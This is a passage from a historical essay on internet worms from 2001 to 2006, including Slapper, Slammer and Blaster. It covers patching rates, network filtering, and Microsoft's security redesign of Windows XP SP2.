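China had patched least, and its share nearly doubled. But Taiwan had patched almost as little and its share fell by more than half, while the British and American shares hardly changed, so no protective effect is visible. The test is weak because Nimda targeted nearby addresses more often, which makes its apparent distribution depend on where the volunteers were, and because some of the scanning came from leftover Code Red infections. These problems could easily hide a modest benefit, though a large one would probably have shown up.

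After Nimda, some site owners stopped using IIS. *Another worm, more patches* (Webster, 2001) reproduced advice from the consultancy Gartner, which urged businesses hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look at alternatives immediately. Prettejohn's October survey counted 131,417 sites that had moved away from IIS, mostly to the free web server Apache. That was little more than 1% of the sites on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's overall share rose that month.

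Both worms were still spreading in the spring of 2002. IT World Canada reported that the network security company Arbor Networks had seen infections from about five million addresses since September, though address changes must have inflated that figure. Arbor thought that one Code Red variant was gaining machines every month, while another company, TruSecure, saw a slight decline overall. Researchers at TruSecure and SecurityFocus agreed that a major reason the worms survived was that people kept connecting new machines without patching them.

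Prettejohn (2002), in *June 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, still saw a benefit. He wrote that about one in six newly tested IIS shopping sites already had a backdoor just before Code Red, and that the clean-up had removed most of these backdoors. Worms at least draw administrators' attention to machines that a quieter intruder may already control. This is a good argument, but Netcraft's 2001 figures support it poorly, because they show the worm-related backdoor at 10% in July and 11% in October. Either the improvement came later or he was also counting other backdoors.

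### Slapper

The Code Red survey began five days after the main outbreak, so it can't show how people were patching beforehand. In 2002 the security consultant Eric Rescorla could start sooner because a colleague warned him that the developers of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts web connections, were about to announce a serious flaw. He assembled a sample of 891 servers by searching Google for random dictionary words, then monitored them from the day of the announcement (Rescorla, 2003, *Security holes... Who cares?*).

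The flaw was another buffer overrun, and he could test each server for it safely by sending a message that was one byte too long. A patched server rejected the message, while an unpatched one accepted it and overwrote a value that it was about to fill in anyway, so the connection continued normally.

A week after the flaw was announced on 30 July, owners had fixed only 23% of the servers, and after two weeks less than a third. When the Slapper worm appeared on 13 September, more than six weeks after the announcement, almost 60% were still vulnerable. Faster patching might have been expected, because the flaw let an attacker take over the web server and these administrators had chosen to install security software. Most also ran Unix and supposedly knew what they were doing. Patches were available within minutes of the announcement, and every major supplier of free Unix-type systems released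 its own update within about two days.

Rescorla fitted a simple curve to the first four weeks. With V as the percentage still vulnerable and t as the number of days since the announcement,

V = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t)

The second term represents owners who were going to patch their servers. About 11% of those remaining did so each day, which halved their number about every six days. The 60 represents a larger group who apparently were not going to patch at all.

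Patching started again when Slapper arrived, and the curve for the following weeks levels off at about 33%. The earlier curve had been nearly flat for some weeks, so this second burst is hard to explain by anything except the worm. The burst included about 27% of the sample, or some 240 servers that would probably have stayed vulnerable for much longer. This is the best evidence from these years that a worm outbreak makes people patch.

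This evidence covers the fixing of only one flaw, however, and some of it depends on a few large companies. Two sudden drops in vulnerability in August came from the hosting firms SecureSites and Verio fixing many servers at once. Another hosting firm, Alabanza, fixed none of its servers in the first 27 days and all of them after the worm appeared. Hosting companies were generally better at patching than owners with a few machines. On day 27, 15% of Verio's servers were still vulnerable, compared with 71% of servers on networks that had no more than four in the sample.

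Owners who had kept up with earlier updates were also more likely to patch. Those who had the latest version of OpenSSL before the announcement fixed 70% of their servers in the first four weeks. Those with versions a couple of years behind mostly fixed fewer than 10%, and those with the oldest versions fixed none. Rescorla found universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers among the owners of unpatched machines, so not all of these machines had been abandoned.

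The owners who responded rarely did more than the announcement seemed to require. Changing one line in a configuration file would have removed the danger on most servers, but no more than ten of the 891 appeared to have done this. Many suppliers' notices didn't mention this option. The first corrected version of OpenSSL had a defect that let outsiders crash the server, and the developers released a replacement within about ten days. At the end of the study, 14% of the servers were still running the defective version. Rescorla concluded that people will install only a limited number of security fixes, so vendors should get the first one right.

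### Forty per cent before, forty per cent after

Lemos (2002) reported in *Security holes aren't being filled* that three in ten of the servers Rescorla studied were still vulnerable in November 2002. Roughly 40% of administrators had patched before Slapper and another 30% after it. Rescorla thought the two groups were different kinds of people, and that the late group was not simply lazy. An administrator wary of faulty patches may reasonably let others try them first and act only when an attack is circulating.

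Sean Donelan had noticed a similar pattern, which he called the "40/40 rule" in a discussion of Rescorla's study on a mailing list for North American network operators (Donelan, 2004, *Re*). He said that about 40% of vulnerable machines get the patch before an exploit appears and about 40% after it, whatever the publicity or severity. He said the same split held among organisations, because a team of administrators usually patches nearly all of its computers or nearly none.

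Slapper fits the first half of the rule well and the second half less well, since the later group was closer to 30%. Donelan also claimed that the amount of notice makes hardly any difference, and that about 60% of machines will be vulnerable whether the exploit arrives after two weeks or six months. Rescorla's figures show that notice beyond a month makes almost no difference, but that the first weeks do matter, since 77% of the servers would still have been vulnerable to a worm released one week after the OpenSSL announcement. Donelan based the rule on experience and gave no data, so it is best to keep the rough proportions and drop the claim about timing.

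The rule suggests that a worm scare prompts a large group of owners to patch who didn't act when the flaw was published, but leaves perhaps a fifth to a third of machines unpatched. The owners who respond to the scare have also decided, consciously or not, to wait for the next worm. Rescorla called this "a pretty dangerous strategy" because attackers often have a working exploit long before administrators hear of it. The OpenSSL flaw, for example, became known only after an administrator caught somebody using it.

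## Slammer, 2003: filtering the traffic instead of fixing the machines

Owners who wait for a worm to appear before patching need time to patch. Code Red took most of a day to spread, but Slammer took about ten minutes. It appeared just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and exploited a buffer overrun in SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database program, and in MSDE, a desktop version that other companies built into their own products. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines in those ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and were sure the true number was higher.

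### A doubling time of 8.5 seconds

Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single packet. An infected machine sent that packet and went straight on to the next address, so only the speed of its connection limited how fast it could scan. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, usually from an address where no computer existed. Early in the outbreak, the average machine infected with Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second, compared with about six for Code Red.

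In the growth formula K = r·V/A, Slammer's scan rate r was nearly 700 times Code Red's and its vulnerable population V about a fifth as large, so its growth rate K was about 140 times as high. The formula therefore gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, compared with Code Red's 23 minutes, and Moore and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds. To stop the growth, defenders would have had to clean each infected machine within about 12 seconds on average. The worm slowed after three minutes only because it had filled the networks with its own packets, by then 55 million a second.

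Slammer's speed also made earlier clean-ups less valuable. Before Slammer, a flaw on fewer than 20,000 machines seemed too rare for a scanning worm to exploit, but Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population that small in under an hour.

### Six months with a patch

Microsoft had issued a patch on 24 July 2002 and labelled it critical. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) explains why so many owners still hadn't installed it six months later. The patch required an earlier bundle of updates, Service Pack 2, and administrators had to make many of the changes by hand. A second patch in October was just as awkward to install, and it undid the first patch's protection unless the administrator chose a particular option. Service Pack 3 was much easier to install, but it came out only eight days before the worm, and many firms were probably still testing it.

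Many people didn't know they had the program. At least two security products installed MSDE by default, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that some medical equipment contained the vulnerable code. At the security company TruSecure, half of the 4,000 computers on the corporate network were vulnerable. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had patched all its servers in July 2002, but infected desktop computers still clogged its network.

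Microsoft had left some of its own servers unpatched. A spokesman admitted that administrators "didn't get around to it when they should have", according to InformationWeek's *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003). After the outbreak, the company reissued the October patch with an easier installer (Microsoft, 2003).

Panko calls the failure to patch "professional malfeasance". That seems fair for administrators who knew they ran SQL Server and ignored a critical patch for half a year, but his own account makes it hard to apply to people with a hidden copy of MSDE. The number of infected machines doesn't show how common either group was. Microsoft had sold more than a million copies of SQL Server, but an unknown share of them had the patch, and firewalls kept the worm from reaching others.

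The product's default setting added to the problem by opening a network port even for the many people who used the database only on the machine where they had installed it. A message in *Is it time to block all Microsoft protocols in the core?* (2003), from the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list, asked why the installer didn't prompt users first.

### Cash machines and emergency calls

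Slammer did harm by flooding networks and putting databases out of action, though it contained nothing designed to damage data. Panko reports that most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines became unavailable and that Continental Airlines delayed some flights after going back to paper. Near Seattle, emergency dispatchers for two police departments and at least 14 fire departments also had to work on paper. Most broadband customers in South Korea lost their connections.

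Most of these organisations were disrupted by traffic from their own infected machines. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) points out that an organisation's link to the internet is usually much slower than the connections inside its buildings, so a single infected machine could fill that link. The flood of packets also crashed routers and switches.

### Blocking port 1434

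Network operators responded by filtering the port the worm used. Less than five hours after the outbreak began, Call (2003) reported in *New worm / port 1434?* that the worm made up almost 20% of one network's traffic and that the network was blocking it at every outside connection. The FBI's infrastructure protection centre took 13 hours to issue its first advisory.

Slammer was unusually easy to filter because all its packets went to port 1434, which little important internet traffic used. Many sites blocked the port within an hour. The filters brought the flood of traffic under control but did nothing to limit infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm.

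Filtering also left the infected machines as they were. Two days after the outbreak, someone on the NANOG mailing list wondered whether a hacker had broken into the roughly 5,000 machines that were still infected and patched them. Another poster replied that most of them were "still blasting away" and that networks were dropping the packets. Sean Donelan wrote on the list in March 2003 that the large backbone networks had dropped the packets to manage traffic, not to protect users. Their filters could not stop the worm from spreading because it had too many other routes.

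Operators disagreed about how long to keep the filters. William Allen Simpson thought that only filtering kept the internet working, and he wanted everyone to help clean up the infected machines so that the filters could be removed. Clements (2003) replied that the worm was no longer causing a meltdown, and that operators should remove the filters as resources allowed and investigate infected machines when they noticed them.

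Many carriers objected to filtering on principle. John Kristoff, who worked on DePaul University's network in 2003, paraphrases their view in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) as being that their job was to deliver packets and they were not "Internet firewall providers". A participant quoted by DeLong (2003), in *Providers removing blocks on port 135?*, said that backbones should filter only at a customer's request, but that consumer providers should protect people who can't protect themselves. Ullrich (2003), in *What do you want your ISP to block today?*, added that filtering would save a provider money on handling abuse complaints.

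Incentives to fix infected machines were weak in any case. Jon Lewis, an engineer at the provider Atlantic Net, argued that infected customers would fix their systems sooner if nobody filtered the traffic for them. But another operator replied on the NANOG list that hosting companies could bill customers for worm traffic and so had little reason to prevent it. The same operator asked what everyone would do when a worm used port 53, which nobody could block without breaking much of the internet because it carries the lookups that turn names into internet addresses.

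Lewis meant to keep his own filter until it did more harm than good, and it was still in place in May 2005. He writes in *Blocking port udp/tcp 1433/1434* (Lewis, 2005) that when the company last removed it by accident, the worm promptly infected a customer's machine, whose only protection more than two years after the outbreak had been the company's filter.

### Could automatic filters have stopped it?

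Code Red had already led researchers to ask whether automatic filters could act in time. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated an outbreak among 360,000 vulnerable machines, in which each infected machine tried ten addresses a second. They compared two kinds of filter. Blacklisting blocks traffic from addresses known to have the worm, so the system has to detect each newly infected machine separately. Content filtering blocks any packet that contains a known piece of the worm, so one detection is enough to block every copy.

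The worm counted as contained if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, it infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours. Even with every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting had to begin within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours.

Faster worms left much less time to respond. If each infected machine made 1,000 infection attempts a second, content filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer's machines each made 4,000 attempts a second but had fewer targets to find, so their rate was equivalent to about 830 a second in a population the size of Code Red's. A filtering system covering the entire internet would therefore have had roughly two minutes to recognise Slammer and begin blocking it.

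Filtering enough of the traffic was an even harder problem. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered at their borders, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 largest networks held it below 5%, because so much of other networks' traffic passes through them. But against a worm making 100 infection attempts a second, filters at the 100 largest networks couldn't keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted, because the worm spread along the roughly 1% of paths between vulnerable machines that they didn't cover.

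By a rough calculation, blocking 99% of paths would have achieved little against Slammer. Its early K was between 250 and 300 an hour. If the remaining open paths were spread evenly, K would have fallen to between 2.5 and 3 an hour, still higher than Code Red's 1.8.

Nobody seems to have measured how much automatic containment organisations later installed. The version that worked best in the simulations needed the largest carriers to filter together within minutes, and Kristoff wrote in 2023 that many operators still refused to filter traffic by default. A system on that scale almost certainly never existed. Panko also warned that a centre able to command routers worldwide within seconds would hold a great deal of power, and that an attacker who impersonated it could do far more harm than Slammer.

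Some local measures did last. Slammer spread over UDP, a type of traffic that needs no reply, so at DePaul Kristoff limited each 100-megabit section of the network to sending 10 megabits of UDP traffic a second to the outside world. Ordinary programs rarely needed more. Staff didn't always maintain the limits properly, but a version was still in use in 2023. Because the cap works whatever port or flaw a worm uses, it is one of the few responses to Slammer that clearly count as lasting change.

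A few of the emergency filters have also outlasted the worm. In 2023 Kristoff found that Northwestern University's network still dropped harmless queries that happened to use port 1434. Such leftover filters have occasionally been useful. Kristoff says in *Remembering SQL Slammer* that they hampered a later kind of attack that used SQL Server to flood other people's networks.

### The long tail

Like Code Red, Slammer disappeared when a machine restarted, but in 2003 an unpatched machine would usually catch it again within minutes. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, reports that 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day scanned port 1434 in 2003 and 2004. His figures come from DShield, which collects firewall logs from volunteers.

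The decline from there was uneven. For *Internet Background Radiation Revisited*, Wustrow, Karir and colleagues monitored a mostly unused block of 1/256 of all internet addresses for a week each February. In 2008 the UDP share of the packets jumped from 7% to 50%, and they confirmed that Slammer caused the spike. They called it "puzzling" to see a large outbreak five years after the first. However, it would have taken only about 150 infected machines, running at Slammer's average 2003 speed, to produce the whole increase.

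Liston (2010), in *Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity*, complained that people had written Slammer off as "background radiation" and asked volunteers to spend October 2010 reporting infected machines to their owners and providers. *SQL Slammer Clean-up* (Liston, 2010) reports that, of 47 addresses that had regularly reached his sensors, about 13 seemed to have gone quiet by the end of the month. But the total number of addresses he saw in a day rose from 54 to 79. The first figure was unusually low, so the rise may mean little, but a month of phone calls and emails had not visibly reduced the total.

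Then in March 2011 the scanning suddenly collapsed. The table combines DShield's daily figures, including those in Shortt (2011), *Port 1434*, with weekly counts from the security firm Team Cymru. The weekly counts come from Wilde (2010), *Daily Reports Summary for week ending 2010-11-01*, Wilde (2011), Monnier (2011) and Wilde (2012).

| Period | DShield: addresses per day | Team Cymru: addresses per week |
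|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | 20,000–30,000 | – |
| October 2010 | 165–235 | 1,740 |
| 1–7 March 2011 | 109–158 | 350 |
| 8–14 March 2011 | 151, falling to 30 | 233 |
| 15–20 March 2011 | 33–52 | 32 (to 21 March) |
| March 2012 | – | 147 |
| November 2016 | about 50 | – |

Team Cymru's count had dropped by four-fifths before that March. DShield's fell much less over the same months, so a change in Team Cymru's data may explain part of the difference. Both series show the sharp fall in mid-March.

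Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* considers several explanations for the fall in attacks. The earthquake in Japan could not have started it, because the fall began on 9 March, two days earlier. Microsoft released patches at about the same time, but none concerned SQL Server, and machines still open to a flaw from 2002 were evidently not receiving updates. Kaspersky also rejects the idea that one large provider had started filtering, because attacks fell in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain, and no provider operates in all of them. But every infected machine scans addresses around the world, so blocking a few busy ones in one country would reduce attacks everywhere. A reader at a German university told Shortt that a single address had sent two-thirds of the Slammer traffic reaching the university in the days before the fall. Better evidence against a single provider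 is that the number of infected machines Kaspersky could see fell from 711 in almost 50 countries to 296 in 18.

In November 2016 Ullrich still saw about 50 addresses a day. After he removed known research scanners, 28 were left, and he couldn't tell whether those were infected or belonged to other researchers. That same week the security company Check Point began to see a "massive increase" in Slammer attacks, aimed at 172 countries. Maya Horowitz, a researcher there, told SC Media that the company had seen attempts to reach servers but not the worm itself. Check Point's *April's Most Wanted Malware* (2017) reports another rise, affecting 4% of businesses. Check Point's figures describe targets rather than infected machines. At Slammer's 2003 speed, one infected machine sends as many packets in 12 days as there are internet addresses, so a few machines could account for both surges.

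By 2023 the worm was effectively gone. Kristoff monitored about 300 systems around the internet for several weeks and received no Slammer packets. One infected machine scanning at the worm's original speed should have hit those systems about 24 times a day in total, although flaws in the worm's random number generator made each copy skip many addresses.

### Patching, filtering or old age

Filtering explains some of the early decline. It also makes all the later counts harder to interpret, because sensors can't detect an infected machine if its provider drops its packets. Restarts explain little of the decline, because even 150 infected machines scanning at the 2003 speed would hit any given address about every two hours. An exposed server would therefore soon be reinfected after a restart unless somebody patched it, filtered its traffic or retired it.

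No survey tested the same database servers week after week, as researchers had done with web servers after Code Red, so how much of the decline was due to patching is unknown. Patching probably contributed most in the first months, when the outbreak was recent and Microsoft had just made the patch easier to install. Machines still infected in 2010 had gone more than seven years without the patch, and their owners were unlikely to start patching. The slow decline in later years therefore more plausibly came from machines being retired. Retirement can't explain a fall of three-quarters within days, as happened in March 2011. New filters or some other coordinated action would explain it better, but nobody has identified any.

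In *The 20th Anniversary of the SQL Slammer Worm*, SQL Server consultant Brent Ozar doubts that owners learned much about patching. He has the impression that far more of his clients' servers are now behind firewalls, though he has no figures. Most of the servers his monitoring service covers still lack the latest updates, and many are several years behind.

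## Blaster, Sasser and the redesign of Windows, 2002 to 2004

Code Red and Slammer showed that Microsoft could not count on every owner to patch in time. Between 2002 and 2004, the company changed Windows so that worms would have trouble infecting even an unpatched machine. These changes are the strongest candidate for a lasting benefit from the early worms.

### The Trustworthy Computing memo

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo that security now came before new features, a priority he called Trustworthy Computing. According to the full text in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), his main argument was that customers would not adopt .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, unless they trusted it. He also mentioned the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and "a number of malicious and highly publicized computer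 viruses". He wanted security fixes to reach customers automatically.

Gates didn't name the viruses, but Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* later traced the memo to a series of attacks that included Code Red, Nimda and the email worm "I Love You". Michael Howard, a security engineer at the company, gives a fuller account in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). He belonged to a small team that helped developers make Windows features safer, but there were far too many for it to reach. After Code Red and Nimda, the people who maintained Microsoft's compiler, which turns source code into programs, started thinking about how it could add protection automatically. In December 2001 Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates, and soon afterwards another executive, Craig Mundie, presented the plan that became the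 memo.

Howard wrote his account twenty years later for a company celebration, so it may be neater than the events were. But in his memo Gates also mentions a programme to make IIS secure by default, which dates from the autumn of 2001, when Nimda spread. The worms probably didn't start Microsoft's security work, but they helped win the chairman's support for it.

### A month without new code

In February 2002 Microsoft stopped writing new Windows code for a month while developers took security training and then searched the existing code for flaws. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) describes a halt only on the next server version, which became Windows Server 2003. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) reports that the head of Microsoft's privacy office made it sound like a halt across the company.

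Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, admit that this "security push" crammed work that belonged in every stage of development into a short time. Microsoft therefore made the work a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, which its leadership authorised in about 2004. At the design stage, engineers list what a program has to protect and every way an attacker could reach it. While writing the code, they use automated tools to scan it for mistakes such as buffer overruns, and other tools to feed the program malformed input and see what breaks. Before release, a separate team reviews the product's security. Microsoft made the procedure mandatory for software that connects to the internet or handles personal data.

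The early results were good. IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, needed only one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was off by default. Earlier versions had spread Code Red and Nimda. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early for firm conclusions, and a count of bulletins only includes flaws that someone has found and reported.

The procedure has lasted, and Microsoft still described it as fundamental to its development work two decades later. In the company's anniversary collection, James Forshaw, an outside researcher who looks for flaws in Windows, writes that exploitable bugs are "definitely harder" to find than they were 20 years earlier. But he adds that there are more places to look, partly because security improvements usually make a product more complex. Microsoft had listed more than 7,600 vulnerabilities in its products over those years, so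 patching was still necessary.

### Blaster and Sasser

In mid-January 2003, the Windows security specialist Russ Cooper called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" for Microsoft, in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly one year later trustworthy computing a work in progress* (2003). Slammer arrived ten days later, and Blaster followed in August.

Blaster exploited a buffer overrun in RPC, a Windows service that lets a program on one computer call programs on another. The service ran on ordinary desktops as well as servers, which put far more machines at risk than Slammer had. Microsoft issued a patch on 16 July 2003, a working exploit was public by 26 July, and the worm appeared on 11 August. Windows Server 2003 had the flaw too, even though it was the first version of Windows to go through the security push, a month of training and code review.

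Blaster infections at first doubled about every nine minutes. Sensors covering 1/256 of the internet's addresses detected about 106,000 infected addresses in a day. Microsoft's figures were much higher. TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs* reports that Windows Update found the worm on more than 16 million machines after January 2004, and that about 8 million of them used Microsoft's tool to remove it. Microsoft's figures cover months rather than a day, and the sensors missed any machine whose network blocked the worm's traffic. The worm probably infected millions of machines, but nobody has an accurate count.

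Blaster's author programmed it to flood a Windows Update address. Microsoft retired the address, which customers didn't need for updates, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update* reported. Removing the worm from infected machines was harder. In August and September 2004 it was still scanning from about 90,000 small networks, and the removal tool had made little visible difference to the scanning.

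Sasser followed at the end of April 2004, exploiting a flaw in a login service that Microsoft had patched about two and a half weeks earlier. One security company estimated that it had infected 500,000 to 1 million machines, according to Network Computing's *Fast-Spreading Worm Has Infected As Many As 1 Million PCs*. Microsoft's response had become faster. One of its security managers told Naraine (2005), in *Sasser*, that recovery took 38 days after Blaster and five after Sasser. She didn't define recovery, and the faster response had not prevented the infections.

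### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

On 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster appeared, somebody released a worm to remove it. Welchia, also known as Nachi, entered machines through the same RPC flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Infection with Welchia thus worked much like an inoculation, leaving the machine immune to Blaster. Welchia's author had set it to remove itself in 2004.

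Welchia did a lot of harm. Before attacking an address, it sent a ping, a short message that checks whether a computer is there, and the pings from many infected machines overloaded their networks. Welchia disrupted both Air Canada's check-in system and the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. Owners had no chance to test the patch Welchia installed, and their computers could restart in the middle of important work.

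Nobody seems to have counted the machines that Welchia patched, but Blaster's survival into 2004 shows that Welchia missed a great many. The patch it installed fixed only one flaw and did not protect against further flaws in the same RPC service, which Microsoft patched in September 2003.

### Monthly patches

Two months after Blaster, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, promised monthly patches, simpler installers and new "safety technologies" that would protect Windows even if owners had not installed a patch or none yet existed (Microsoft, 2003). He wanted customers with well-protected networks to be able to install seven in ten patches on their own schedule, according to eWeek's *Ballmer security tops Microsofts priority list*.

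The first monthly batch came out that October. InternetNews' *No more weekly Microsoft patches* reported that, in the speech announcing the change, Ballmer said customers felt they had to "drop everything" for each new patch. A fixed date lets an organisation book staff and outages in advance, which removes a common reason for delaying patches. However, a finished fix may wait weeks before customers get it, although Microsoft still released emergency patches immediately.

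### How Service Pack 2 blocks a worm

The safety technologies arrived in August 2004 in Service Pack 2 (SP2), a free update for Windows XP. SP2 made nearly every step of a Blaster infection harder. To infect a machine, Blaster had to connect to port 135, send the RPC service a request that overran a buffer, and get the service to run the attacker's code. The infected machine then fetched a copy of the worm and began scanning.

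The most important change was a firewall that was on by default. Windows Firewall lets in replies to connections the computer has opened but drops unsolicited incoming traffic. A worm's first packet to a new machine is unsolicited, so the firewall can stop it from reaching the RPC service. The packet then can't exploit a flaw in that service, even one that nobody has discovered or that the owner hasn't patched.

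Windows XP already had a firewall before SP2, but it was off by default. In *Part 2*, Microsoft's technical guide to SP2's network changes, Andersen and Abella (2004) say that many users found the firewall too difficult to switch on. They add that Blaster would have done far less harm if it had been on by default, whether or not users had installed the patch. Few responses to worms are so clearly documented as reactions to a particular outbreak.

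A firewall blocks attacks on every flaw in the services behind it, so it removes the machine from V, the vulnerable population in the growth formula K = r·V/A. If nine in ten of Blaster's potential victims had been behind firewalls, the worm's doubling time would have been roughly 90 minutes instead of nine minutes.

Some programs have to accept incoming connections, so a firewall must let some traffic through. SP2 therefore also reduced what an outsider could reach. It disabled two little-used messaging services and made RPC refuse most calls that didn't come from a valid account. A worm usually has no account on the machines it attacks, so it can't deliver its malicious request even if the program has a flaw. Microsoft also moved much of the RPC service to an account with fewer privileges, which limits what an attacker gains by taking it over. To avoid breaking older software, it still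 allowed anonymous calls, but only through "named pipes", a channel that Windows file sharing also uses.

Memory protection helps when a malicious request gets through anyway. In a typical buffer overrun, the attacker sends instructions disguised as data and gets the program to run them. With Data Execution Prevention, Windows marks the parts of memory that hold data, and the processor does not run anything stored there. The program crashes, but the worm does not gain another machine to spread from. Microsoft's *How to Configure Memory Protection in Windows XP SP2* notes that the hardware version works only on certain processors, and few PCs had one in 2004. Attackers later learned to reuse pieces of code already in the program instead of supplying their own, so chip makers and Microsoft added more defences.

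SP2 also limited how many unanswered connection attempts a computer could have open at once. Ordinary programs rarely reach the limit, but a worm trying random addresses reaches it constantly because most of those addresses never answer, so the limit lowers the worm's scan rate r. It applies only to TCP, the type of connection Blaster used, so it wouldn't have slowed Slammer.

Finally, the SP2 installer prompted users to turn on automatic updates. According to figures Microsoft gave Naraine, 200 million customers were patching automatically by May 2005, and use of the feature had risen by 320% since SP2's release. For these customers, the removal rate μ no longer depended on whether they heard about a flaw or were frightened by a worm.

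### Infection rates by version

Since January 2005 Microsoft has used automatic updates to distribute a tool that removes common malicious programs and reports what it finds. In March 2006 the tool ran on 270 million computers. *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (Keizer, 2006) reports that 89% of the machines the tool had cleaned had SP2, but only because so many of the machines running the tool had SP2. If every version of Windows had run the tool equally often, SP2 would have accounted for 3% of the cleaned machines, and the two earlier releases of XP together for 63%. SP2's infection rate was therefore about a tenth of the average for those two releases.

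Newer versions also mostly did better in later reports. Rains, in *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, puts Vista's rate for the first half of 2007 at 60% below SP2's and 91.5% below the original XP's, which implies that SP2's rate was about a fifth of the original's. The table adds figures from Microsoft for 2009, Microsoft (2013) for early 2013, and BetaNews' *Windows 7 shows higher infection rates than XP in last quarter* (2014) for the end of 2013.

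| Period | Newer version | Older version | Newer version's rate compared with older |
|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2006 | XP SP2 | XP original and SP1 | about a tenth |
| First half of 2007 | XP SP2 | XP original | about a fifth |
| First half of 2007 | Vista | XP SP2 | two-fifths |
| Second half of 2009 | Windows 7 and Vista SP2 (32-bit) | XP SP3 | under half |
| First half of 2013 | Windows 8 | XP | a sixth |
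| Last quarter of 2013 | Windows 7 | XP | 7% higher |

The last row shows how much depends on what the tool looks for. Microsoft had just begun to detect Rotbrow, a program that had seemed harmless since at least 2011, and that was enough to reverse the order. (BetaNews gives the rates as 25.9% and 24.2%, but they are per thousand computers, as the 2.59% and 2.42% in IT Pro's *Windows XP has lower infection rate than Vista and 7* confirm.)

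Matthew Braverman, who wrote the 2006 study, told Keizer that he couldn't give SP2 all the credit, because its users were also more likely to have automatic updates and perhaps less likely to open dangerous attachments. The 2013 figures partly address this problem. On every supported version of Windows, between 12% and 20% of computers encountered malicious software, so differences in exposure can't easily explain a sixfold difference in infection rates. However, the encounter figures cover only computers with Microsoft's real-time security products.

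A third bias may work the other way. The 2006 percentages imply that well over 90% of the tool's runs were on SP2 machines. SP2's share of all Windows computers must have been lower, because the tool didn't run on Windows 98 or NT and mainly reached people with automatic updates. The older machines it missed were probably in worse condition than those it checked.

Most of these infections weren't worms, so the removals of Blaster are more relevant. Naraine (2005), in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, reports that 79% of these removals were on computers running the original XP, 21% on SP1 and almost none on SP2. But SP2 also included patches for the flaws that Blaster and Sasser exploited, so the patches alone may explain the difference. Testing the new defences requires a flaw that SP2 left unpatched.

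### The test of August 2006

In August 2005, the Zotob worm exploited a new flaw less than five days after the patch. Schneier (2005) wrote in *The Zotob Storm* that some networks were "brought to their knees" while others didn't notice. Zotob mainly threatened Windows 2000, which had not received SP2's protections.

The flaw that Microsoft patched in August 2006 looked worse. It was in the Server service, which handles file sharing, and affected all the main versions of Windows, including XP with SP2. An attacker could exploit it over the network without the user doing anything. The US Department of Homeland Security issued a public warning, and experts cited in *With Exploits Out, MS Braces for Worm Attack* (Naraine, 2006) said a worm seemed inevitable.

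Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks disagreed. In *MS06-040 Exploit* (2006), he predicted fewer infections than Zotob had caused, and he soon estimated a total of 20,000 to 50,000, against 100,000 to 200,000 for Zotob at its peak. The exploit could take over only Windows 2000, XP before SP2 and the original Server 2003. He also pointed out that many internet providers now blocked the ports it needed, and that laptops with SP2 were less likely to carry an infection into an office.

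He seems to have been right. Attackers added the exploit to an existing bot, Mocbot, but a week after the patch Virus Bulletin's *MS06-040 fears spread* (2006) described the threat as minor. Microsoft said very few customers seemed to be affected. SecureWorks' *Mocbot/MS06-040 IRC Bot Analysis* notes that the exploit was not known to work on SP2, although a failed attempt could still crash the machine. SP2's memory defences should produce a crash instead of an infection.

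This is much better evidence for the redesign than the infection rates. Unpatched SP2 machines had the flaw, attackers were exploiting it within days, and Stewart made his forecast before the outcome was clear. It doesn't show how much SP2 contributed, though, because port filtering by internet providers and home routers also shielded many older machines from the attack.

Seltzer (2006), in *The End of the Worm Era*, thought SP2 was perhaps the biggest reason for the change. Three years earlier, after Slammer, he had blamed administrators who failed to install "a simple patch". Now he argued that defence had become easy, because a firewall in its default configuration would stop almost any such attack. He wrongly cited the 3% figure as SP2's share of all removals, but the corrected comparison still supports him.

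Marc Maiffret of eEye had warned against this kind of optimism in 2005. He told Naraine that there had been no big worm since Sasser only because nobody had decided to write one, and that worms are bad for attackers because they make people patch. The events of 2006 are only partial evidence against him. Attackers did use the new flaw and reached few machines, but they were building botnets to send spam, not trying to infect as many computers as possible.

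### Old machines, other vendors

Machines without the update remained a problem. Windows 2000 never got SP2's firewall, and people who reinstalled XP from an old disc got back a system that Blaster could infect. Microsoft's tool was still removing 500 to 800 copies of Blaster every day in late 2005, and Jason Garms of Microsoft thought most of them came from such reinfections.

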